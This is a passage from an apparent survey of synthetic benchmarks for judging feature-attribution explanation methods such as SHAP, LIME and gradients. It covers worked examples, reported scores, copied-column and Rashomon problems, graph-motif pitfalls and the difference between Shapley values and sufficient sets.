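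*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) uses known distributions to help calculate conditional Shapley values, which require the expected prediction when only some features are known. On a real table, a researcher can only estimate this expectation, and the estimate may be poor where there are few similar rows. The paper's library, XAI-Bench, draws its columns from distributions with known formulas, such as the multivariate normal, so it can calculate the distribution of the missing features exactly.

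A two-column case shows how. XAI-Bench's linear tables give the columns weights of 0, 1, 2 and so on, so with two columns the raw label is simply *x*₂. Let both columns have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.5, and suppose a model has learned the rule. For a row with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 2:

- with neither feature known, the expected prediction is 0;
- with only *x*₁ known, it is 0.5, because the expected value of *x*₂ is half that of *x*₁;
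- with *x*₂ known, it is 2, whether or not *x*₁ is known.

If *x*₁ comes first it adds 0.5, and if it comes second it adds 0, so its conditional Shapley value is 0.25. For *x*₂ the additions are 2 and 1.5, which average 1.75. Like the unused credit-card column in the lender's table, *x*₁ gets a share of the total (an eighth) even though its weight in the rule is zero. The library can also compute interventional Shapley values, and the one for *x*₁ would be zero, so the tester still has to choose which exact answer to treat as the truth.

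Liu and colleagues scored explanations by their Pearson correlation with these exact values. One test used a neural network, a nonlinear additive rule and columns with a correlation of 0.5. SHAPR, a version of SHAP for dependent features, scored 0.93. Ordinary SHAP scored 0.81, LIME 0.71 and randomly generated explanations 0.00. SHAPR's lead is unsurprising because it is designed to estimate the same quantity used as the standard.

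Correlation between columns also affected another of the library's measures, which correlates each feature's score with the change in the prediction when that feature is unknown. On the linear table with independent columns, most methods scored above 0.9. LIME's score fell by up to 90% when the columns were almost perfectly correlated, which a benchmark with only independent columns would not have shown.

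### Truth for each row

The Boolean tables of 2020 already listed the relevant features for each row, but several later papers have presented such row-level truth for tables as new. In *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, Moustafa (2025) claims the first synthetic datasets designed for local evaluation. A year later, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say they believe theirs is the first faithful local truth for tabular data. Akhavan Rahnama had also discussed an earlier "switch" table in 2023. One of its columns comes from a mixture of two bell curves, and the curve that a row's value comes from decides which other columns generate the label. The curves overlap near zero, so a value in that range doesn't show which columns were used.

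*Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, another early attempt, used a standard tied to the method it was testing. Amiri, Weber and colleagues built a loan table of 54 rows from equations for job history, credit score and debt ratio. To get a true explanation for each row in LIME's format, they fitted a linear model to the nearest rows in the table, using LIME's own regression settings. The comparison can show whether LIME's altered copies resemble rows from the table, but not whether a local linear fit is a good explanation, because the standard is also a local linear fit.

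The number of neighbouring rows also distorted the scores. LIME's average closeness to the truth was 0.41 with 50 neighbours and 0.60 with only 5. Amiri and colleagues called this improvement artificial because, with so few rows, many of the true coefficients were zero, which shortened the distances. With 25 neighbours, the average was 0.18 for getting all three features in the right order and 0.32 for getting the second feature right. If these are shares of cases, they are almost the same as the 0.17 and 0.33 expected from random ordering.

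Moustafa's much larger proposal has 12 labelling rules, including straight lines, concentric spheres, a formula for the impedance of an electrical circuit and two interleaved half-moons. Combining them in every way from two rules to twelve produced 4,082 tables, each with 10,000 rows and 48 features. Within a table, different groups of rows are labelled by different rules, and the dataset stores the rule and features that determine each row's label. Moustafa then trained a standard model on every table and kept 11 tables, spaced evenly from the worst model performance to the best. The score combines the share of true features found, avoidance of false ones and agreement in rank. Moustafa tried it on LIME and on Anchor, which explains predictions with short rules, but reports only qualitative findings.

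This design may have a flaw. The 12 rules need 1 to 10 features each, for a total of exactly 48. If each rule has its own columns, as this suggests, no column is left to indicate which rule applies to a row. Unless the values reveal the group, even an ideal model would have to base its predictions on several rules at once, and the stored features would not match the ones it used. Choosing tables by model performance adds to the problem, because a mismatch on the hardest table is especially likely to come from the model rather than the explanation.

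Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this by taking the row-level truth from the trained network. They use the ssin-2c rule with three columns, each restricted to steps of 0.01 from 0 to 1. A feature's true importance is the amount by which the network's output drops when that feature falls by one step. The altered row is still a valid row of the table, and nobody has to choose a baseline. The table below gives the average SIM, the overlap between two sets of shares:

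| Method | SIM |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.98 |
| LORE | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.64 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.56 |

(LORE derives its scores from local decision rules, and DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activity with that for a baseline input.)

The gradient's near-perfect score follows almost directly from the definition, because a change of 0.01 is so small that the resulting drop is practically the slope, which is what the gradient measures. Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT used zero as their baseline, so they measured the contribution of each feature's whole value. In the ssin-2c row worked out earlier, *x*₁ has by far the largest contribution but the smallest slope, so a method that calculated the contributions perfectly would score badly here.

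The results also do not include a random or uniform control. If the network's slopes follow the rule, the true shares near the origin are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. An explanation that gave all three features the same score would have a SIM of 0.76 there and 0.68 at the row worked out earlier. The last four methods have average SIMs below both values.

### A benchmark with noise and interactions

Katakam (2026) tested a new gradient-based method, AGOP-IxG, on three harder tables. It multiplies a row's gradient by a matrix that summarises the gradients across the training data, which strengthens the directions that matter often and removes weak ones. Each table has 5,000 rows, 20 columns and three possible labels. The generator computes one score per label, adds random noise and picks the label with the highest score.

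In the linear table, the scores are weighted sums of the first five columns. The sparse nonlinear table uses the same number of columns but adds sines, squares and a product. The interaction table uses six columns, and its scores are

*s*₀ = *x*₀*x*₁ + *x*₂,  *s*₁ = *x*₃*x*₄ + *x*₅,  *s*₂ = *x*₀*x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₄

The remaining columns are pure noise. For each row, Katakam takes the slope of the noise-free score with respect to each column, multiplies it by the column's distance from its mean, and turns the absolute results into shares. The networks were right on 92.1%, 85.1% and 84.0% of the test rows, and only correctly classified rows count. The results are averages over four repetitions:

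| Method | Spearman, linear | Spearman, sparse | Spearman, interaction | Share given to noise columns, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

LIME almost matches the best method on the linear table but comes last on the other two, so someone who tested only additive rules would have recommended it. On the interaction table, 63% of LIME's total score goes to noise columns, compared with 70% if all 20 columns were scored equally.

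A correlation of 1 is practically out of reach in the two nonlinear tables, so correlations of about 0.5 are not as poor as they look. Each label's score depends on only two to four of the 20 columns, and most methods give the other columns small, unequal scores instead of exact zeros. As in the earlier 20-column example, this limits the correlation to 0.52 with two true columns, even if a method orders them perfectly. The limit is 0.62 with three true columns and 0.70 with four. On the sparse table, SHAP and AGOP-IxG are therefore closer to the limit than their correlations suggest.

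The row-level truth is also debatable because it uses only the winning label's score, while the label depends on how all three scores compare. Suppose a column in the linear table had the same weight for all three labels. Changing its value would shift all three scores equally and never change the label, but the column would still count as a true feature. A network could ignore it and predict just as well.

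Katakam reports that the network reached 100% accuracy on training data in which some of the labels were wrong. The network must have fitted those wrong labels too, which it could not have done using the rule alone. Some of the importance that explanations gave to noise columns may therefore accurately reflect what the network learned.

### Do results on simple tables carry over to real ones?

Most of the older designs have few columns and no noise, and their rules usually add up one term per column. The rules in XAI-Bench are additive in this way, except for one family that switches between two lists of weights. Each of these simplifications can favour some methods. Additive rules favoured LIME in Katakam's test, and LIME's weakness did not show in XAI-Bench when the columns were independent.

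The tables have few columns partly to limit computation, since exact Shapley values require the expected prediction for every subset of features. A table with 11 columns has 2,048 subsets, and one with 20 has more than a million. Katakam's version of the Adult table has 104 columns after encoding, which gives about 2 × 10³¹ subsets.

To get closer to real data, Liu and colleagues imitated two real tables, one on wine quality with 11 features and one on forest fires with 12. They measured how the real columns vary together and drew artificial columns with the same pattern. For the wine table, a model gave each artificial wine a quality rating based on the most similar real wines. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the artificial wine columns differed from the real ones by 0.20 on average and the ratings differed by 0.23, which Liu and colleagues consider a good fit.

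The leading methods ranked in the same order on the imitation wine table, with SHAPR at 0.95, SHAP at 0.83 and LIME at 0.75. Further down, the order was less stable. MAPLE, another method that fits local linear models, scored below LIME on the wines (0.69) but slightly above it on the forest fires (0.80 to 0.78). These tables have realistic correlations, but the wine ratings no longer come from a readable rule. The exact Shapley values describe the trained model, so making the table more realistic meant losing the record of the true features. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, say that there is "almost certainly a gap" between synthetic and real datasets, and recommend trials with people on real data afterwards.

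Katakam's study includes a direct comparison with real tables, where nobody knows the true features, so it used a substitute called ROAR (remove and retrain). The tester takes the columns that a method ranks highest, replaces their values with the column averages, trains a new model and measures how far accuracy falls. A faster fall means a better ranking, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better.

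| Method | Area on Adult | Area on Credit Card Default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.394 | 0.381 |
| Gradient × input | 0.394 | 0.383 |
| LIME | 0.395 | 0.374 |
| SHAP | 0.397 | 0.376 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.401 | 0.379 |

AGOP-IxG had the best Spearman correlation on all three synthetic tables but came last on Adult and third on Credit Card Default. LIME, the worst on both nonlinear tables, came first on Credit Card Default. This reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because ROAR evaluates one global ranking made by averaging the local scores, whereas the synthetic tests evaluated each row. The ROAR differences between methods are also tiny, at most 0.01, and Katakam concludes that no method dominates on the real data.

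ROAR can also be unreliable when columns are correlated. On Adult, accuracy rose slightly, from 81.5% to about 82%, after removing the top 5–10% of columns chosen by four of the five methods. Katakam suggests that the retrained model switched to correlated substitutes. If so, removing a column that mattered to the first model can leave accuracy unchanged, and the method that correctly identified it gets no credit.

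## Does a trained model use the features that generated its labels?

If retraining can push a model towards a correlated substitute, the original training could have done the same. Most synthetic benchmarks are built on the assumption that a model that predicts the label well must use the columns that determine it. The simplest counterexample is a dataset with a copied column, because the model can predict the label equally well from the copy.

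Suppose a lender's table lists each applicant's debt as a percentage of income twice, once from the applicant's bank (*B*) and once from a credit bureau that copies the bank's figure (*C*). A programmer labels applicants high-risk if *B* is above 40, so *B* is the only true feature by the data-based standard. All three models below label every row correctly:

| Model predicts high risk if | Features it uses | Precision of an honest explanation | Recall of an honest explanation |
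|---|---|---|---|
| *B* > 40 | *B* | 1 | 1 |
| *C* > 40 | *C* | 0 | 0 |
| (*B* + *C*)/2 > 40 | *B* and *C* | 0.5 | 1 |

An explanation that wrongly gave *B* as the feature used by the model *C* > 40 would get a perfect score, even though changing *B* never changes that model's output. It would therefore rank above an explanation that correctly gave *C*.

These models can make different predictions only when the two columns differ. For an applicant with *B* = 55 and *C* = 20, only the model that uses *B* alone predicts high risk, and if the values are swapped, only the model that uses *C* alone does. But the table has no such applicants, and collecting more rows from the same source would not produce any.

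The resulting model depends on the training procedure. Because *B* and *C* are equal, a linear model's score *w*₁*B* + *w*₂*C* equals (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*B*, so only the sum of the weights affects the predictions. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, changes both by the same amount each time. Weights that start at zero therefore end up equal, while random starting weights keep their initial difference. A decision tree picks one column for each split, and column order or chance may break the tie. The programmer's use of *B* to generate the labels does not make any of these procedures favour it.

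### Why high accuracy doesn't settle the matter

Copies in real tables are seldom perfect, which helps a tester a little. Suppose the bureau's figure falls on the wrong side of 40 for one applicant in 100. A model that uses only *C* is then right 99% of the time, so a tester can rule out reliance on *C* alone only if the trained model is more than 99% accurate. High accuracy shows that a model uses a feature only if no model could be that accurate without it.

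Testers can sometimes calculate the highest accuracy a model could reach without using a given feature. In Cortez and Embrechts' ssin-2c rule, the third column has the smallest weight. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that ignored this column could label at most about 93% of rows correctly. The network that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained on this rule had a precision and a recall of 0.98, so it must use the third column, though this doesn't show how much. The calculation is easy because the three columns are independent. With many correlated columns, the tester would have to check every combination that could stand in for a true feature.

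A model can reach perfect accuracy without using all the features it was meant to use. *AttributionLab* describes an image dataset in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. A network reached 100% accuracy on the training data but used only the objects at the edge. The paper attributes this to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the existence of many equally accurate models that use different information.

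*Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026), a survey of 16 image benchmarks, describes a dataset that Ross and colleagues deliberately made ambiguous. Each image is a 5 × 5 grid of cells in four possible colours, so it is practically a table row with 25 categorical columns. A model can learn to check either whether the four corners match or whether the three middle cells of the top row all differ.

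Another dataset from Ross and colleagues has handwritten digits with a grey patch in the corner. The shade of the patch depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Randomizing the shade is equivalent to breaking the link between *B* and *C*, so a network that relies on the patch will do badly on the test. But a tester has to suspect a particular shortcut before building a test for it.

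### The same problem on graphs

Researchers who explain graph neural networks (GNNs) met this problem early. A GNN makes predictions from nodes and the edges that connect them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Many benchmarks plant a small pattern, called a motif, in a larger graph and treat it as the correct explanation. Faber and co-authors (2021) questioned this practice in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. Later papers, including *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) and *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), describe the pitfalls:

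- **Bias terms.** Suppose a network has to tell graphs with motif A from graphs with motif B. It can look only for B, while a constant in the network (the bias term) produces the answer "A" whenever B is missing. No honest explanation can then find motif A, because the network never uses it.
- **Redundant evidence.** The network may need only part of the planted motif, so an explanation can be complete without including all of it.
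- **Trivial explanations.** Simply naming the nearest nodes may score well, although it requires no knowledge of the network.
- **Weak networks.** If the network predicts badly, a poor score may reflect its training rather than the explanation method.
- **Misaligned networks.** The network's architecture may make it concentrate on parts of the graph outside the motif.

Most of these also apply to tables. For example, if every customer is either a tenant or an owner and the table has a column for each, a model can use the owner column alone. A benchmark that lists "tenant" as the true feature for tenants would mark an explanation wrong for correctly identifying the owner column as the one the model used.

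*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found redundant evidence in a well-known benchmark whose planted motif is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. The house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square or the triangle alone. The paper therefore recommends searching for the smallest motif that each network needs. This takes more work, but it bases the standard on the network's behavior rather than the designer's intention.

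The planted truth is sometimes right, and *GInX-Eval* (2023) offers a way to check it. It removes edges from the graphs, fine-tunes the network on what is left and measures how much worse the predictions get. Removing the planted edges made predictions much worse, while removing the other edges made no difference, so the planted edges did carry the information. However, on all but one of the datasets with a planted truth, removing random edges worsened predictions about as much as removing the planted ones, partly because a random selection includes some planted edges and losing a few may be enough.

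Faber and co-authors proposed three new datasets to avoid the pitfalls and tested five explanation methods. *GraphFramEx* (2022) lists the accuracy of the networks in that study as 0.81 to 1.00. At the lower end, almost a fifth of the predictions were wrong, so a poor explanation score could still result from the network rather than the explanation method.

### Writing the model by hand

A tester who writes the model knows which features it uses. In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2021) replaced trained models with transparent classifiers and ran explanation methods on them as if they were black boxes. For the lender's table, the tester would use the rule *B* > 40 as the model, and an explanation that named *C* would be wrong. The survey of image benchmarks describes an image version of the study. Each image is a grid of cells on a black background, and half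 of the images contain a certain pattern. The classifier checks only for this pattern, so the pattern is the correct explanation.

Stefanowski reports that the explanation methods did poorly even on these simple classifiers. As the number of features grew, rule-based methods failed to recover all the features in the true rule. Methods that give importance scores missed some relevant features and gave others the wrong weight. Training did not cause these failures, because the classifiers were not trained. Guidotti also showed that an explanation can be wrong about the features even when its simplified model closely matches the classifier's outputs.

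Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that hand-written rules work only for explanation methods that use just inputs and outputs. For example, the output of the lender's rule jumps from 0 to 1 at *B* = 40 and is flat everywhere else, so the plain gradient is zero for every feature in almost every row. Those zeros are correct but useless as an explanation, and we can't infer much from them about how the gradient performs on a neural network.

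*AttributionLab* avoids this limitation by building real neural networks and setting their weights by hand. The main network identifies the most common colour in an image, which requires recognising exact numbers. Its basic unit is

*G*ᵢ(*x*) = ReLU(ReLU(*x* − *i*) − ReLU(*x* − *i* − 1))

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For whole numbers, *G*ᵢ(*x*) is 1 if *x* is greater than *i* and 0 otherwise. To detect the number 5, the network subtracts *G*₅ from *G*₄. An input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0. Three such detectors, for the red, green and blue values, recognise one colour, and later layers count the pixels of each colour.

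One of the networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as ResNet-8, a small standard image network. Every pixel in a coloured patch affects the result by the same amount, so the correct explanation is known for each pixel. Pixels of the predicted colour count for the prediction and pixels of the other colours count against it.

DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, correctly highlighted the coloured patches. But it gave some pixels positive scores and neighbouring pixels of almost the same colour negative scores. This would not have shown up in a test that used only the size of the scores and ignored their signs.

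The researchers also added a mode in which the network responds unpredictably to colours it was not built to recognise, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar inputs. In this mode, the common practice of measuring a pixel's importance by changing it and watching the output became unreliable, because the output could change for reasons unrelated to the pixel's importance. Replacing a patient's blood pressure with zero to test its importance carries the same risk.

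The paper treats its networks as a sanity check rather than a full evaluation, since results on hand-built networks alone might be biased. One success doesn't prove that a method works on every network of a certain kind, although one failure is enough to disprove it. Trained networks also tend to do much messier arithmetic than a neat colour counter.

### Models that add up exact contributions

A less drastic option is to train a model whose form reveals what it does, such as the logistic regression in *OpenXAI*. This solves the copied-column problem because the coefficients show any split in weight between *B* and *C*.

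*OpenXAI* also has a synthetic table designed so that the most accurate model must use the intended features. Its rows form well-separated clusters, each with its own relevant features, and the columns within a cluster are independent. This removes obvious substitutes such as *C*. But the guarantee applies only to the most accurate possible model, so a less accurate trained network may use other features.

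Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, allow for curves and interactions as well as straight lines. They use models that are sums of separate terms:

*F*(*x*) = *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ

Each term depends on one feature or a small group of features. A term's value for a row is its exact contribution to that row's prediction, so the true contributions vary from row to row, unlike fixed coefficients. The paper tests LIME, SHAP, SHAPR, MAPLE and partial dependence plots (PDP). PDP averages the prediction over the dataset with one feature held fixed.

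The methods' scores mean different things, so the researchers first convert them to contributions. LIME and MAPLE give slopes, so the researchers multiply each slope by the feature's value. They also rescale LIME's slopes, because LIME standardises the columns first. SHAP gives the difference between a contribution and its average, so the researchers add the average back.

Interactions need another step, because SHAP may score debt and missed payments separately while the model has a single term for their product. The MatchEffects algorithm finds the smallest groups of features for which SHAP's scores can be compared with the model's terms. If the product contributes 1.2 to the prediction, the algorithm adds SHAP's scores for the two features and compares the total with 1.2. This is fair, but it makes the test less strict, because a method that gave the full 1.2 to debt would score as well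 as one that gave 0.6 to each feature.

The first test used 2,000 randomly generated formulas with different numbers of features and interactions. All methods became less accurate as features and interactions were added, and SHAP did best overall. LIME failed to produce explanations for many of the harder formulas, which made it seem to improve with more features. Whether LIME or MAPLE was more accurate depended on whether error was measured as cosine or Euclidean distance.

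The second test used models trained on real data. The errors below are average cosine distances, where 0 is a perfect match. A GAM (generalized additive model) sums smooth curves, and the neural networks in this test sum the outputs of smaller networks.

| Data | Model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
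| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS (reoffending risk) | GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS (reoffending risk) | Neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| HELOC (credit) | GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| HELOC (credit) | Neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |

*OpenXAI* found almost the opposite on HELOC, where LIME scored far higher than SHAP. The two studies used different models and measures, and they also defined the true explanation differently. *OpenXAI* used coefficients, which are slopes like those LIME estimates, while Carmichael and Scheirer used contributions, which SHAP estimates.

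SHAP's near-perfect scores follow from how Shapley values are calculated for a sum with one term per feature. Switching a feature from its value in a background row to its value in the explained row changes only that feature's term, regardless of the order in which features are switched. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's contribution minus its average contribution over the background rows, and adding that average back gives the exact contribution. This also works for a term that depends on a group of features, because their Shapley values always add up to the change in that term. Any error comes from SHAP's approximations, such as examining only a sample of the possible feature combinations.

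Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR did worse than SHAP, since SHAPR is meant to improve on SHAP when columns are correlated. But SHAPR estimates conditional values, so it also gives credit to columns outside the formula. That counts against SHAPR in their test, but it helped in Liu and colleagues' test, which used conditional values as the ground truth.

LIME's errors are more informative. LIME estimates slopes, but the conversion should correct for this if the model is close to linear around the row. LIME's error of 0.949 for the HELOC GAM suggests that its linear fit was poor, or that multiplying a local slope by the feature's whole value approximated a curve badly.

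### Intervening on a trained network

Most models that people want explained are neither hand-written nor simple sums. For these, a tester can change an input and record how the output changes. Of the 16 image benchmarks in the survey, only FunnyBirds, by Hesse and colleagues (2023), defines its ground truth this way. Its images show computer-generated birds with parts such as beaks, wings and tails. A beak's importance is how much the network's output falls when the beak is removed. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is similar to images the network was trained on.

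Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted this idea to tables in their test on the ssin-2c rule. They generated about 4 million rows, kept 10,000 for testing and used the rest to train a network with three layers of 128 neurons. In symbols, their true importance of feature *j* in a row is

*g*ⱼ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with feature *j* one step lower)

where *f* is the network's output and one step is 0.01.

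In the copied-column table, this definition would show whether the model responds to *B* or to *C*. It doesn't require an accurate model. The ground truth is just as well defined for the same study's time-series classifier, which has an F1 of only 0.63. A feature that is already at zero can't go any lower, but this affects only about 3% of the possible rows.

Taking the truth from the network rather than the rule also matters. Three columns with 101 possible values each allow only 1,030,301 different rows, so most of the test rows probably also occurred in the training data, and the network is accurate on nearly the whole table. But the labels only determine whether the output should be above or below the cut-off, so two networks can agree on every label and still respond differently to a small change in the input.

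The plain gradient scored far better on SIM than the other five methods, at 0.98. All six methods ranked in the same order on KL, where lower is better, from 0.09 for the gradient to 3.81 for LIME.

For a step of size *h*, a Taylor expansion shows how little room this definition left for any other winner:

*g*ⱼ ≈ *h* · (slope for feature *j*) − (*h*²/2) · (curvature for feature *j*)

The common factor *h* cancels out in SIM, which leaves the gradient plus a small correction for curvature.

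Changing the size of the step shows how much depends on this choice. Take the row with *x*₁ = 0.95, *x*₂ = 0.2 and *x*₃ = 0.5 again, and apply the definition to the weighted sum inside the ssin-2c rule. The last two columns show how two perfectly calculated explanations would score:

| A feature's importance is the drop when it falls by | True shares (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) | SIM of the gradient | SIM of the contributions |
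|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.12, 0.64, 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 20 steps | 0.25, 0.53, 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| All the way to zero | 0.75, 0.12, 0.13 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

On this sum, exact Shapley values and exact Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both equal the contributions. If the researchers had set features to zero instead of lowering them by one step, these methods would have scored perfectly and the gradient would have scored badly. However, the network turns the result into a probability, so its output isn't a plain sum. For a tiny step, this multiplies all the drops by nearly the same factor and barely changes their shares, but the effect of a large step is harder to predict.

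The row one step lower is in effect the definition's baseline, although the paper counts it as an advantage that the definition needs no external one. If Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients had used that row as their baseline instead of zero, they too would have come very close to the gradient. Much of their poor score is therefore due to the choice of baseline.

The image part of the same study, which removes whole parts of black-and-white birds, partly supports this. The gradient scored only 0.378, about the same as DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients (0.380 each). But these images differ from the table in many other ways, and a method that closely resembles the ground truth doesn't always score better. RISE, which hides random parts of the input and records how the output changes, came first on the time series with 0.522 but only fourth on the images with 0.343.

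The one-step definition still gives the right answer for someone who wants to know what would happen if a feature were slightly lower, but a poor one for an applicant who wants to know which feature accounts for the gap between their score and an approved applicant's. A tester should choose the question first, then check whether any competing method simply calculates the chosen answer.

Some studies are openly circular, judging explanation methods against the output of another explanation method. DFKI lists several that use SHAP scores as the ground truth, and one that uses occlusion, which covers part of an image and measures the effect. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) instead took a close match with LIME's explanations as evidence that its image benchmark's ground truth was correct, so the benchmark can hardly be a neutral test of LIME.

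The choice of ground truth may also help explain why benchmarks disagree about the best explanation method. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart found no consensus across the 16 image benchmarks, which together tested 32 methods. They attribute this to differences in models and datasets, but the benchmarks also define importance differently. Most only mark where the important pixels are, while a few specify the sign or size of each pixel's effect.

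## Can one prediction have several correct sets of true features?

Definitions of importance can disagree even about a rule with two inputs. Suppose a lender sends an application to manual review if the applicant has missed a payment (*x*₁ = 1) or has recently moved house (*x*₂ = 1). The rule is *x*₁ OR *x*₂. Suppose also that each condition holds for half of all applicants, independently of the other, so three quarters of applications go to review.

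For an applicant who meets both conditions, either the missed payment or the move is enough on its own to trigger the review. Shapley values divide the credit equally. With the whole table as the baseline, the average output is 0.75. Learning that either *x*₁ = 1 or *x*₂ = 1 raises it to 1, so whichever feature comes first adds 0.25 and the other adds 0. Averaged over the two orders, each feature receives 0.125.

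Another applicant has missed a payment but hasn't moved. The missed payment adds 0.25 if it comes first. If *x*₂ = 0 comes first, the average falls to 0.5, and the missed payment then adds 0.5. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.375. The value for *x*₂ is −0.125, the average of −0.25 and 0. But the missed payment guarantees a review whether or not the applicant has moved, so a list with only *x*₁ is also correct. This list is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that its features are enough to produce the prediction and no smaller selection from them would be.

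The flipping test used earlier for Boolean tables, which changes one feature at a time, gives another answer.

| *x*₁, *x*₂ | Review? | Shapley values | Minimal sufficient sets | Relevant by flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Yes | 0.125, 0.125 | {*x*₁} and {*x*₂} | Neither |
| 1, 0 | Yes | 0.375, −0.125 | {*x*₁} | *x*₁ |
| 0, 0 | No | −0.375, −0.375 | {*x*₁, *x*₂} | Both |

For the applicant who meets both conditions, the flipping test finds no relevant features. This is the right answer if the question is whether clearing the missed payment would have prevented the review, but it doesn't explain why the review happened.

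Here the list of true features is ambiguous even though the tester knows everything about the model, whereas in the copied-column problem the tester didn't know which column the model used. If the tester records only *x*₁ for the first row, an explanation that names *x*₂ scores zero, although *x*₂ was just as sufficient. If the tester records both features, either one-feature explanation gets a recall of 0.5. It would be fairer to store every minimal sufficient set and score the explanation against the closest one, but there can be many sets. For example, if a rule requires any five of ten warning signs, a row with all ten has 252 minimal sufficient sets.

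### Shapley values and sufficient sets

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, argue that Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets are two different kinds of correct explanation. In one of their examples, a rule scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

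A review that calls a film both "nice" and "very good" scores 0.9. The minimal sufficient set is "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" isn't in the sufficient set, but it gets about three times as much credit as "very" because the review would still have scored 0.7 with "nice" if "good" had been missing.

The same split can occur with numbers. Camburu and colleagues cite the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero, an example from the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to this point, along which *x*₁ is always the smaller value, so it gives *x*₁ all the credit. Shapley values give each feature 0.5, because raising either one from zero has no effect until the other has risen too.

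Both kinds of explanation can leave out something important. Another of the rules rates a beer by adding its scores for appearance, smell and taste. One review earns +1 for appearance, +0.6 for smell and −0.6 for taste, a total of 1. Appearance alone gives the same total, so the minimal sufficient set omits smell and taste, even though the rule counted both. The Shapley values include them, but give the word "smell" 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, which hides that the smell and taste scores cancelled exactly.

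Removing features can also create misleading scores. A third rule scores only the smell and attaches each adjective to the nearest aspect in the sentence. It gives the review "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" a score of −0.3. The word "Tastes" gets a Shapley value of +0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar", although the rule does not score taste. This happens because when "Tastes" is removed, the rule attaches "horrible" to the smell, which lowers the score.

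Some researchers have used synthetic data to compare SHAP with methods that look for sufficient sets, as if both had the same target. Camburu and colleagues note that the datasets happened to suit both kinds of explanation, but that this wasn't mentioned in the papers. With data that followed the OR rule, the comparison would have favoured whichever kind of explanation the tester had chosen as the truth.

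### A feature that only cancels noise

Both features in the OR rule carry information about the target. A suppressor variable, by contrast, is unrelated to the target by itself but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give a medical example. A marker in the body reveals a disease, but its normal level differs between the sexes, while the disease is equally common in both. To put numbers on this, let *y* be 1 for patients with the disease and −1 for the others. Code sex as *x*₂ = 1 or −1, and suppose that it shifts the marker reading by the same amount:

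*x*₁ = *y* + *x*₂

Here *y* is the signal and *x*₂ is the noise. If the disease affects half the patients of each sex, there are four equally common kinds of patient:

| Disease (*y*) | Sex (*x*₂) | Marker (*x*₁) | *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Sex alone does not predict the disease, because each sex has one row with the disease and one without. The marker alone gives the correct diagnosis for at most 75% of patients, because a reading of 0 occurs both with and without the disease. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ gives the correct diagnosis for every patient.

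A short derivation shows why a linear model needs a weight of −1 for sex. Write *n* for the noise, so that *x*₁ = *y* + *n* and *x*₂ = *n*. Then

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ = *w*₁*y* + (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*n*

If *y* and *n* are independent and average zero, the mean squared error is

(1 − *w*₁)²·Var(*y*) + (*w*₁ + *w*₂)²·Var(*n*)

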